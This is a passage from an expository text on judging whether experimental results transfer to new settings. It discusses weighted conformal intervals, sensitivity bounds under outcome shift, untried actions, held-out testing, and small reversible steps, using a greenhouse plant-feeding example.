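|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 1,000 | Finite |
| 0.99^k | 2 points | 99 | Finite |
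| 0.95^k | 0.4 points | 19 | Finite, but depends on few trials |
| 0.85^k | 0.1 points | 5.7 | Infinite |

The last interval is infinite because a 90 per cent interval can leave out at most 10 per cent of the total weight, and the new trial, whose error could be anything, holds 15 per cent. For the same reason, an agent with only nine trials can't reduce the weight of any of them without making the interval infinite.

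Barber and colleagues tried weights of 0.99^k on Australian electricity data from 1996 to 1999. Ordinary 90 per cent intervals contained the true value 85.2 per cent of the time. The weighted intervals contained it 89.0 per cent of the time but were 7 per cent wider. When they also gave recent data more weight in fitting the model, coverage was 89.3 per cent and the intervals were narrower than the ordinary ones. After they shuffled the data, which restores exchangeability, all three methods had coverage close to 90 per cent.

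The agent has to choose the weights without looking at the results, and it never observes the distances in the bound, so it must judge roughly how conditions drift. Barber and colleagues add that if the new trial is nothing like the old ones, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

### How large a shift would overturn the conclusion

In a new setting, the agent may have no outcomes, only the characteristics of the people or plants there. Sensitivity analysis can then estimate how well an experiment's conclusion would hold up under a shift of a given size. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* describes a method in which the user chooses a number Λ of at least 1. The method assumes that, among people with the same measured characteristics and the same treatment, each outcome is between 1/Λ and Λ times as likely in the new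 setting as in the experiment. Setting Λ to 1 gives the usual assumption behind reweighting. The method also requires outcomes to lie within a limited range.

Ignoring sampling error, the method gives the narrowest interval guaranteed to contain the average effect under these assumptions. It first reweights the experiment to match the new population. To find the highest possible average outcome in one treatment group, it multiplies every participant's weight by 1/Λ. Then, starting with the highest outcomes, it raises weights to Λ times their original values until they again add up to 1. Starting with the lowest outcomes instead gives the lowest possible average.

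Suppose that, after reweighting, 80 per cent of plants thrive with a feed and 50 per cent without it. With Λ at 1.2, the share that thrive in the new greenhouse could range from 76 to 83 per cent with the feed and from 42 to 58 per cent without it, so the effect is between 18 and 42 percentage points. The interval first includes zero when Λ reaches about 1.58. An agent that can't commit to one value of Λ can use this tipping point, because it only has to judge whether a shift that large is plausible.

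In simulations where an unmeasured characteristic differed between the settings, intervals with Λ at 1.4 had an average width of 1.36 and contained the true effect 98 per cent of the time. With Λ at 2, the average width was 2.76, compared with 14.6 for bounds that assumed only that outcomes fell within a limited range. An ordinary 95 per cent interval that ignored the shift was 0.80 wide but contained the true effect only about 70 per cent of the time. Its coverage fell from about 50 per cent with 200 participants to under 10 per cent with 5,000, because the interval narrowed around the wrong value.

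The bounds can still be too wide to help with a decision. With yes/no outcomes and Λ at 2, their average width was 0.98, about half of the full range from −1 to 1. The user also has to choose Λ, because the experiment's data can't determine it. By contrast, the random-shift intervals for multi-site experiments estimate the unseen differences from the measured ones, and the worst-case search for classifiers relies on a selection diagram. As a rough benchmark, the researchers suggest comparing outcomes between, for example, younger and older participants who received the same treatment. If a characteristic known to matter changes the probabilities by a factor of 1.3, an unknown one might plausibly do the same.

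### Actions that nobody has tried

None of these methods can test a symmetry that links tried actions to an untried one. Hypotheses that differ only about the untried action fit the record equally well, however long it gets. The same was true for the agent whose dogmatic prior kept it from trying kelp.

*Just Trial Once* (2025) applies this limit to AI models that advise people such as doctors. Suppose a hospital has run a randomized trial of a model that sends alerts, and then wants to use an updated version. If the new version sends alerts about a kind of patient for whom the old one never did, the trial has no data on the effect of those alerts, so the result could lie anywhere in the range of possible outcomes. The trial can still expose a false assumption about the actions it did include. For example, if the model affects care only through its alerts, patients who got no alert should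 do as well as similar patients in the group without any model.

An agent can get indirect evidence by holding out whole actions from training. *PerturbRx* (2026) tests a model of drug responses on randomly chosen records, all for drugs that also appear in the training data, and on 42 drugs that the model has never seen. The second test is stricter because the model has to predict the drugs' effects from their molecules. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026) similarly separates new configurations of familiar tasks from entirely new tasks. An agent can also hold out settings, and *Approaches for enhancing extrapolability in process-based and data-driven models in hydrology* (2024) describes leaving out one site or one year at a time.

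Holding out whole actions applies the symmetry assumption to actions rather than to individual trials. If the agent fits its model to some feeds and tests it on nine others, the error for a tenth new feed has at most a 10 per cent chance of exceeding all nine test errors, provided the ten feeds are exchangeable. They aren't exchangeable if the agent tried the safest-looking feeds first. The sample size for this bound is nine, even if the agent tested each feed on a thousand plants.

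Deliberately varying conditions can expose a false symmetry before the agent relies on it. An agent that has always used seaweed feed in strong light can assign half the plants to shade by coin toss and see whether it still works. With the plants divided equally, the difference between the effects in light and shade has twice the standard error of the overall effect, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes four times as many plants as detecting the overall effect. The test also covers only the conditions that the agent thought to vary.

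Repeating old trials is cheaper, but it can show only whether old actions still work as before. If the agent switches to kelp in May and the plants do badly, the cause may be either the kelp or a change in the greenhouse. Keeping a few plants on seaweed helps to separate the two. If 80 per cent of seaweed plants used to thrive, the chance of four in a row failing would be only 0.16 per cent if nothing had changed, so four failures would point to the greenhouse. These repeats also suit a conformal test, because the feed stays the same and so can't cause a change in the ranks.

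When the agent does try something new, it can take small steps. Suppose each extra 0.1 ml of feed changes the distribution of results by at most 0.01. Barber and colleagues prove a bound that implies an interval based on independent trials at the current dose loses at most 2 percentage points of coverage after one step, but could lose up to 20 after ten steps taken at once. Small steps are slow, because the agent needs at least nine trials at each new dose before it can build a fresh 90 per cent interval. They also rely on an assumption about doses the agent hasn't tried. If the feed burns roots above 5 ml, going from 4.9 to 5.1 ml kills the plant even if all the earlier steps went well.

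Reversibility limits the damage when that assumption is wrong. If the agent raises the dose for one plant in a separate pot, a mistake can kill only that plant, whereas adding the same dose to the shared water tank could kill the whole crop. But an agent that plans to undo a step by flushing the soil is also predicting what flushing will do. It should test flushing on a pot at a dose it knows is safe before relying on it at a dose that may not be.
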